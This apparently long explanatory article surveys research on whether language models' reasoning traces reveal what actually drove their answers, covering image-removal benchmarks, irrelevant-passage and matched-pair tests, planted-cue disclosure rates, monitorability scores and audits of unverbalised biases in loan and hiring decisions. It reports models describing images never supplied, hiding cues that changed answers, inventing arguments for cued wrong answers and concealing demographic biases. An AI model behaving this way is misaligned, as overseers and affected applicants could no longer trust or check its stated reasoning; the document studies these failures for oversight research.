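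Removing the image also doesn't show which part of the remaining text the model used to choose its answer. The wording of the question might give the answer away, or the wrong options might be easy to spot. The model might also have seen the question during training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which is some evidence that knowledge of the particular benchmark helps.

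When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as though it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They may be right, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the extra instruction could have lowered accuracy in some other way, such as by making the model less thorough. Either way, a benchmark designer who asks models to guess in order to screen out questions they can answer without the image will miss some of those questions.

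To test how well a model could score on one benchmark using only its text, researchers trained a language model that cannot process images. It had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is very small by current standards, and it learned from 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The result shows that the questions and answer options contain enough clues for a high score, but not that the larger models used those clues.

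When models answered benchmark questions without images, their explanations described an image that would support the chosen answer and seldom mentioned relying on a hint in the wording. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones the same models wrote with real images, although they rely on examples and describe no blind test with readers. Showing that a trace misreports the cause of an answer usually requires comparing several runs. Here a single run is enough, because a spot on an X-ray that was never supplied cannot have caused the diagnosis.

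### A benchmark that does need its pictures

Good design can close much of this gap. The benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tests what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit into a space or who in a meeting is paying least attention. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

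Several choices probably contributed. Models write their own answers, so they cannot work backwards from a list of options. Human annotators wrote 3,466 questions from scratch, and only 522 survived three rounds of review. The few successes without pictures were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra attempted every question three times without its picture, and passed 67 at least once but only 4 all three times. Many successes came on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. Others came on questions whose wording hinted at the answer. One asked what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The model answered that a flash flood had, and cited uprooted trees and exposed roots as visible evidence.

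However, the comparison with the earlier benchmarks is not exact. Guo and colleagues describe the run without pictures as identical in everything else, but the prompt they print for it includes an instruction not to guess and to say so if information is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave no such warning, and they found that telling a model about the missing image lowered its score. The instruction may therefore account for some of the drop from 53.6% to 6.6%, but probably not most of it, because a guess rarely satisfies a marking scheme for free-form answers.

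Even a perfectly clean drop in accuracy when the picture is removed would prove only that the picture matters, not which part of it the model uses. McCoy and colleagues mention an older image classifier that could recognise monkeys but might label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures tended to appear with people. That classifier would fail completely without its images, even though it was using the wrong part of them.

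### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

A researcher can add something irrelevant to the question instead of removing something relevant. If the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, the addition must have influenced the model's answer.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one checkable answer and a full worked solution. Every problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Akimitsu gave each version to each of 38 models ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

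The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Models that reason before answering by default were more accurate overall but lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode (11.4 points versus 13.9), and this difference could easily be chance.

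Another AI model marked the explanations, with the worked solution in front of it. These are the results for the runs that asked for an explanation:

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown (coherence) | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Same answer across five runs (consistency, from 0 to 1) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

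The share of correct answers fell by 13 points, while the fall in coherence was too small to distinguish from zero. A reader who checked only whether each answer followed from its explanation would have noticed almost no change. Asking the same question again would not have helped much either. The passage made answers from models with no reasoning mode slightly more repeatable, because these models tended to settle on the same wrong answer.

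This comparison is properly matched, so it shows that the passage causally influenced the answers. A second AI judge, from a different company, agreed with the first on 97.6% of the answers it rechecked. The effect was larger, at 21 points, on the answers that a simple rule could mark without an AI judge.

It is less clear why the passage hurt the models' performance. They may have used its content in their calculations, or the extra length alone may have caused errors. The experiment did not include a third version of each problem with 37 words of obviously neutral filler, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The study also covers only one subject. Akimitsu withholds the problem texts to keep them out of training data, so other researchers have to request them before they can look for a pattern in the passages.

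Akimitsu draws two conclusions that go beyond the data. The first is that the passage separates recalling a familiar pattern from working out the answer. But a plausible distraction can also mislead a student who works everything out from first principles, so accuracy could drop in either case. The second is that the model "is faithfully reporting" the reasoning that the passage diverted. The coherence marks can't establish this, because they record only whether the answer follows from the explanation, and an explanation composed to fit the answer would score just as well. The markers also saw only the explanation in the visible response, and some models keep their reasoning trace in a separate hidden channel.

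### Pairs in which the right answer changes

Akimitsu's problems kept the same right answer after the change. A model can give the same answer before and after such a change just because it gives that answer to nearly everything, so a researcher also needs to test changes that should lead to a different answer.

In February 2026, this question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. A model that answers "drive" could be right because it noticed that the car is needed, or because it favours driving whenever a question offers the choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguish these explanations by changing the errand. If the person is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the sensible answer is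 to walk.

They built 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the action that human raters prefer. In one, "couch" becomes "lamp", and the thing to be moved is no longer too heavy to carry. Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the cautious action (driving, in the car-wash case) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that action when the constraint is gone. Their measure of selectivity is

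$$S = p_A - p_R$$

$S$ has the same form as the difference between approval rates in the loan example, but here a large value is desirable because it confirms an influence that should exist. A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so it gets $S = 0$ even though it answers every question of the original kind correctly.

| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
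|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but in 18% of trials it also chose the cautious action when there was no longer any reason to. All ten models in the study made this error more often than they missed the constraint when it applied, so the usual one-sided test, which only covers cases where the constraint applies, overstated how well every model did. Such a test can also make a supposed fix look more effective than it is. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate, mostly one-sided set of questions but did not improve its selectivity on the matched pairs.

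Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models with available internal probabilities preferred walking as the distance to the car wash varied from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the need for the car decided the answer, the curve would be flat. In every model the preference for walking fell with distance, in much the same shape as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only lowered the whole curve. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but its curve had this shape too. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to keep its answer at "drive". Its accuracy alone would have suggested that it understood the constraint.

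Li and colleagues say that their claims concern behaviour, not internal computation. But they go somewhat beyond behaviour when they write that GPT-OSS-120B's computation is "of the same kind" as that of the models that failed. The similar curves make this plausible, but different computations could also produce similar curves.

### What a passed test rules out

Accuracy that survives such changes is still informative, because each test rules out the explanations that predict failure on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results rule out a policy of always choosing the cautious action and a policy of always walking when the distance is short, because either policy would have given a selectivity of zero. A model that passes many different tests has fewer possible shortcuts left, and someone deciding whether to rely on it should count that in its favour.

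How much a passed test shows depends on which faulty ways of answering it could have detected. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least affected of the 38 models in the economics experiment, but its accuracy was only about average. Akimitsu notes that a model can be robust in this way by giving the same mediocre answer every time. A model can stay stable under irrelevant changes by never changing its answer, or change its answer under relevant ones by answering at random. It is much harder to do both without responding to something close to the intended feature.

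Two similar questions can still differ in more than the feature being tested. A model could choose the van for the couch but not for the lamp because it has learned which nouns tend to appear near the word "van", without judging weight at all. Adding a pair of questions about a dolls' house couch might expose that shortcut, but other shortcuts would need their own pairs. As a precaution of this type, Li and colleagues wrote versions with an added irrelevant clause, such as one about the colour of the couch, to separate the effect of a useful hint from the effect of extra words.

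Passing a test is also weaker evidence once developers have trained the model on similar examples. McCoy and colleagues found that adding examples like theirs to the training data made the failures less severe. A model trained that way may have learned how the sentences work or only how to handle those particular templates, and its score on them could improve either way.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the cautious action in 12% of the trials where nothing called for it. When it advises someone to drive, its high selectivity makes it likely, but not certain, that the constraint changed its answer.

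## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions it

Changing a question can show that a feature affected a model's answer, but not whether the model's trace mentions that feature. To check the trace, researchers plant a cue in the question, so that they know one thing a complete explanation would have to mention.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 12 reasoning models through 498 multiple-choice questions in four steps:

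1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has moved to the cued option.
4. Check whether the trace cites the cue as a reason for the answer.

The result is a disclosure rate:

$$D = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cued option and whose trace cites the cue}}{\text{answers that moved to the cued option}}$$

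If a trace mentioned everything that decided the answer, removing something it doesn't mention would leave the answer unchanged. In the cases these experiments keep, the model answered differently without the cue, so a trace that doesn't mention the cue has apparently left out a cause of the answer.

Step 3 discards most of the runs. The answer moved to the cued option in only 10,276 of Young's 35,856 runs with a cue, and the disclosure rate is calculated from only those. A model that rarely follows cues can therefore have a lower disclosure rate than one that follows them constantly.

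*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design. In one version, the prompt began with example questions whose options were reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)". This pattern heavily influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their explanations systematically failed to mention it. When the cue favoured a wrong option, the models often argued for that option, and accuracy on a suite of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%.

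### The first results for reasoning models

Those two models wrote explanations because the prompt asked for them. Developers later trained reasoning models to write long traces before every answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Anthropic, where the work was done, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

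The experiments used six types of cue: someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual mark beside one option, an answer in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. For the class of prompts that included the unauthorised-access message, Claude's disclosure rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

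The traces that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than the ones that cited it, which suggests that the omissions were not due to saving space. Disclosure was also lower on harder questions, which is a problem because those are the questions where people most need a trace to help them check the answer.

Chen and colleagues expected that a model would disclose cues more often if it relied more on its trace. To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it for correct results. The disclosure rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another. Much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU, a broad academic test, or 20% on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

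In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Their traces often contained made-up arguments for the wrong answer instead.

A similar thing can happen with an ordinary reward for correctness, not only with an artificial one that deliberately favours wrong answers. In the arithmetic experiment by Jia and colleagues, the share of traces mentioning the professor's guess stayed low even as the model learned to follow it. The low share was not inevitable, since four changes to the training method each raised it substantially.

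Anthropic lists several limits of the work by Chen and colleagues. The set-ups were contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, the models came from only two companies, and the tasks were easy enough for the models to do without a reasoning trace. The method also cannot detect influences that nobody planted. Finding those requires a different kind of audit.

### Different cues and judges give different rates

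The 25% and 39% became the best-known figures in this field, but they do not carry over to other models or even to other tests of the same model. Young measured disclosure rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Model size did not explain the differences.

Young offers three possible reasons for the new R1 result: the model may have changed since the earlier test, the judge may have applied a broader standard, and the cues were more explicit. For example, Young's version of the unauthorised-access cue told the model to use the information, while the original left that up to the model. A model can probably cite a cue more easily when the cue comes with an instruction.

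The results depend heavily on the judge. Young scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the trace depended on the cue. In the other, a program searched the trace for telling phrases and counted any match as disclosure, and a panel of three other models judged the traces with no match.

| Cue | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
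|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate by phrase search and panel but the second-lowest according to Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because many traces repeat what the professor believes without giving it as a reason. A phrase search counts these as disclosures, although they are not verbalisation in the sense used here. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate by phrase search and panel (98.9%) but only the seventh highest according to Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

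Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately. Words that hint at the cue, such as "professor", appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A word search cannot show that a model recognised the cue's influence, and a short final answer leaves out most of the trace, so these results do not establish Young's inference that models recognise the influence internally and then suppress it. Still, users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the cue.

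Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and planted a wrong answer in what looked like metadata. They took the share of runs in which the model chose the planted answer without citing the cue, and subtracted the share in which it chose that answer with no cue present. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5.

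Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but had a middling disclosure rate, while GPT-5.5 disclosed it least but followed it only moderately often. Dhoot and colleagues call an unmentioned cue "concealed", but their figure doesn't show that a model was hiding anything. For several of these models, outsiders can read only a summary of the trace, which can omit a mention that the trace contained. The newest models may disclose even less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less likely to include incriminating information than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

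In all these tests the cue was in the user's prompt. Models that work as agents also read emails, files and web pages through software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cue's location makes a difference. The cues concerned the user's own leanings, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative in a scenario about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model would have to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

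A trace counted as disclosing only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models disclosed less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when it was raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models in a system prompt that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. This test measured the share of all responses that followed the cue without recording the decision. The difference in that share between the tool and the user's message changed by at most 7 points for any model.

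It is less certain that the cue influenced all of these answers. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, which makes the cue's influence more likely. But averaged over the models, between 43% and 58% of the answers in those cases agreed with the cue, and a model that ignored the cue and picked one of the two sides would agree with it about half the time. Some traces may have left out the cue because it did not affect the answer, and this may have been more common for cues that came from a tool.

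### Correcting for answers the cue did not cause

The same problem affects the simple disclosure rate. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of runs without a cue and in 60% of runs with a cue pointing to C. When the cue is present, 30% of the traces that lead to C mention the cue. Some of the other 70% come from runs that would have ended in C anyway, so not all of those traces left out a cause.

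In 100 runs with the cue, 60 end in C. At most 20 of these would have done so without it, so the cue caused at least 40. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the share of runs that end in C without and with the cue, the cue caused at least this fraction of the C answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.60 - 0.20}{0.60} = 0.667$$

The corrected score divides the disclosure rate by this fraction and stops at 1:

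$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{R}\right) = \frac{0.30}{0.667} = 0.45$$

Eighteen traces cite the cue, but at least 40 should have. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) set out this reasoning in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They calculate the score for each question and average it over questions where the cue had a positive effect.

The score gives the model the benefit of the doubt, because it assumes that all 18 of those traces belong to runs that the cue decided. They might not. A model that was going to choose C anyway could still write that the professor's opinion supports its choice. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the score is only an upper limit on $r_c$, the share of cue-caused answers that come with disclosure, and they add a lower limit:

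$$\max\left(0, \frac{D + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1, \frac{D}{R}\right)$$

To get the lower limit, we assume that as many disclosures as possible came from the 20 runs that would have ended in C anyway. All 18 could have, so the true rate in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.45. If 70% of the traces (42) had mentioned the cue, at least 22 of them would have come from the other 40 runs, and the true rate would be between 0.55 and 1.

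More runs do not necessarily narrow this range, but a better-chosen cue can. If the model never picks the cued option without the cue, $p_0$ is zero and both limits equal the simple disclosure rate.

The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to disclose cues more often, and most results improved on both measures. But for one small model on a set of logic questions, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

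Another problem is that weak cues make a perfect score easy to get. If a cue raises an answer's frequency from 50% to 52%, $R$ is only 0.038, and a model gets a perfect score by disclosing the cue in 4% of its traces. With few runs per question, measured effects this small are often noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that when a cue has no effect, about half of the estimates will still be positive. Keeping only the questions with a large measured effect does not solve this, because it selects questions where chance exaggerated the effect. They therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to calculate its score.

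The new rule changed one of their own results. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), the score had seemed to drop late in a training run, as if the traces were becoming less informative. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified to report a score for that stage, and the drop turned out to be noise. Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition and kept every question with a positive measured effect, so noise could distort their scores in the same way.

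The correction barely changes the strongest of the earlier results. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for following a cue, the models did so on over 99% of prompts. Even if they had already chosen the cued answer 30% of the time, $R$ would be about 0.70, and the correction would raise a disclosure rate of 2% to only 3%.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

If a cue caused the answer but the trace doesn't mention it, Zaman and Srivastava would often call the trace incomplete rather than unfaithful.

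To tell the two apart, they sampled each question up to 128 times and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the cue. If the model had merely left the cue out for brevity, they reasoned, it should turn up sooner or later. With $n$ traces that follow the cue, $c$ of which mention it, the estimate is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the cue was a professor's opinion, this figure came close to 0.9 in Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces per question, but stayed below 0.5 in two small Llama models. When the answer was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra traces made almost no difference in any of the three models. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons before answering, the figure rose for all three types of cue, and rose most for the professor's opinion.

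They take this as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the measure can never fall as $k$ grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. At 0.2% per trace, it would be about 0.03. So a steep curve for one cue and a flat curve for another could come from different rates of mention, even if the omissions were of the same kind. The result is also doubtful because only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real, and looking for at least one mention in 16 traces gives the judge 16 chances to produce a false positive.

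The experiment does have a practical use. Someone who suspects that a model defers to authority can run the question 16 times and, with at least some models, has a fair chance of finding a trace that mentions it. Repeating the question would have revealed almost nothing about the metadata, though, and the method doesn't help someone who has only one answer and one trace.

This dispute is partly about the definition of faithfulness, because Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be complete and Zaman and Srivastava do not. Both sides can agree that the trace omitted something that changed the answer. Testing whether the rest of the trace had any effect requires separate experiments on the trace itself.

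### When the model needs the trace to use the cue

A model can use the cue "the answer is C" without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that traces are much more informative when using the cue takes work. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* first replicated the Anthropic test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same result. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose whole-number answers are hard to guess, and kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one of these problems when given a cue, it had almost certainly used the cue.

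METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues the models needed a trace to solve, METR asked them to solve each clue without writing anything first. METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that the models could almost never solve this way. In three of them, the trace plausibly neither showed the work of solving the clue nor mentioned using it.

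That result depends on a relaxed standard. A trace passed if it showed the main steps of working out the clue, even if it attributed them to something else. In one example METR invented, the trace attributes the numbers to a dream but passes because it shows the multiplication and addition. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, as Chen and colleagues had, the models were not reliable even on complex clues. In its prompt, METR also pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them, and it acknowledges that this may have made mentions more common.

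METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the trace and the answer. The o3 model detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used and correctly identified 96.2% of the others as not using one. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the tested model could solve them without a trace.

This is good evidence that an incomplete trace can still reveal that a model copied an answer. But the detector was helped by the type of problem. A correct answer to a very hard problem should come with a derivation, and the trace usually won't contain one if the model copied the answer. A loan decision doesn't need a derivation, so a few sentences about the applicant's debts can support a rejection whether the debts or the postcode decided it.

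Dhoot and colleagues found much the same pattern in newer models when they replaced the plain answer in the cue with a small calculation. For example, a cue might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cue points to option C. With these cues, the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the cue without disclosing it fell from 38 to 5 percentage points above its baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the cues often, but almost always showed the calculation. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it received a different type of puzzle.

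Some of that fall may come from a change in what counted as disclosure. For a simple cue, the trace had to refer to the supplied answer, while for a calculated cue it only had to show the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also note that they cannot tell whether a model that ignored a complex cue was unable to work it out or was less likely to act on it when it had to reason openly.

Whether a model needs a trace to solve a cue depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the 11 models were much better at solving cues that involved multiplying long numbers when they wrote a trace. For Claude Opus 4.8, writing a trace added at most 12 percentage points, because the model could already do most of the multiplication without writing it down. As models improve, they will be able to use more cues without writing out the work. So far, models often show the work anyway, and the rate at which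 they followed a cue without disclosing it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models to satisfy a monitor.

Guan and colleagues argue more generally that incomplete traces can be acceptable. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply this step can still follow the working. The same is true of any omitted step that the reader can fill in. However, a reader who doesn't know about a planted cue cannot fill it in.

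### People leave out causes too

The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects that it is unreasonable to expect a complete explanation from a language model when nobody expects one from a person. A difficult decision depends on a huge number of factors, and people are not aware of all the factors behind their own decisions and would need far too many words to list them.

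Psychologists have run similar tests on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Turpin and colleagues got much the same result with language models when they made "(A)" the right answer to every example in the prompt.

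Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier planted a cue. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and many people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. When Maier gave people a useless hint before the helpful one, they credited the useless one. People could therefore cite a cue that had no effect, a possibility that Fu and colleagues' lower limit allows for.

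These experiments support the essay's point that leaving out a cause is ordinary and need not involve deceit, but the omission can still be harmful. The test keeps only the cases in which the answer moved to the cued option, so the cue was more than one of countless small influences. An explanation can leave out most of what went into a decision and still be useful, but it is much less useful if it leaves out what changed the answer.

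According to the essay, serious unfaithfulness is likely mainly where training pushes a model to hide its reasoning. The reward experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that it can also occur without that pressure. They rewarded wrong answers but did not reward hiding the reason for them, and the traces still hardly ever cited the cue.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A model has learned from a vast number of such explanations. It has an advantage over Maier's subjects because the cue stays in its input, word for word, while it writes. But it may still have no record of how the cue affected its answer.

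## Audits of decisions in which nothing was planted

When nobody has planted a cue, the factors that influence a model's decision come from its training and the details of the case. An auditor first has to find a factor that changes the decisions, then check whether the reasoning traces mention it.

### Searching for factors that nobody has named

Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Miguel Garcia's loan application, built a program that does both jobs. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if changing it flips decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and if it appears as a reason in the traces for at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

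Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair. One factor they found is formal writing. A bank might think formal writing is evidence about a borrower, or it might not want its model to consider it. They leave that judgement to the people who use their results.

The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 texts, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might sway a biased judge. For each factor, GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of the pairs and rejects the factor if too many pairs differ in other ways that matter. The model under test then decides both versions of 200 applications. The program drops any factor that is cited too often in the traces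 or has almost no chance of reaching significance, and tests the rest on more applications.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding 2,500 loan applications and deciding 1,500 university applications. To check that the program could find a hidden influence, they also instructed one model, Gemma 3 27B, to favour certain loan applicants without saying so. The program caught 34 of 40 such preferences. When they instead told the model to state its preferences openly, the program correctly flagged none of the 40 as hidden.

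### Working through the loan case

Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points. When two versions of an application that differed in religion got different decisions, the model cited religion in its reasoning traces 12.4% of the time.

The program uses McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, which ignores every pair with matching decisions. Here is a constructed split that comes close to the published effect and p-value. Of 2,500 pairs, 224 get an approval only in the minority-religion version and 131 only in the majority-religion version. The surplus is 93 pairs, or 3.7%. The test statistic measures how far the 355 flips are from an even split:

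$$\chi^2 = \frac{(224-131)^2}{224+131} = \frac{8649}{355} \approx 24.4$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 8 times in ten million. The program had 84 factors left to test for this model and task, and 84 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms. It therefore requires a p-value below 0.0006 (5% divided by 84), and the p-value for religion is far lower.

The 30% rule is weaker than it looks because some of the flips would have happened anyway, as with planted cues. If chance produces 131 flips in each direction, religion caused only 93 of the 355, or 26%. A citation rate of 12.4% means the traces cited religion in about 44 flips. The traces could therefore have disclosed religion in anywhere from 0% to 47% of the flips it caused, depending on how many of those 44 were among the 93.

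A more reliable result for the same model comes from 1,490 applications, in which Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 percentage points more often. Ethnicity appeared in the traces for 1.7% of the flips. The published p-value implies roughly 120 flips in favor of minority applicants and 30 against. Ethnicity therefore caused at least 90 of the 150 flips, and it appeared in the traces for at most 3% of the flips it caused.

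Arcuschin and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval for each effect. A third of these intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the tests. But the intervals are wider than they need to be, because the method ignores the pairing and treats the two versions as if they came from unrelated groups of applicants.

### What the models favoured and what they disclosed

The unverbalised biases ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are some of them:

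| Model and task | Version the model favoured | Difference (points) | Flips in which a trace cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish language skills | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
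| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

One loan application came from Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved him. The suspicion of fraud is reasonable, so someone who read only the rejection would have no reason to question it. Experiments that regenerate the trace are needed to test whether the remark about fraud led to the rejection or only justified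 it.

Most factors did appear in the traces. For QwQ-32B in lending, the program started with 152 candidate factors. It set aside 124 because they were cited in the traces too often, another 25 showed no significant effect, and 3 remained. Some of the cited factors had large effects. In hiring, an address near the job raised acceptance by 20 points and was always mentioned in the traces. The same factor can also be disclosed in one task and not in another. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test and was cited in 79% of the traces, but it was hardly ever cited in the lending traces.

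A model with a short list of unverbalised biases can still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalised biases in admissions, largely because its traces refer to race and gender so freely. In lending, a factor could even be excluded from the list because Grok's traces described it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

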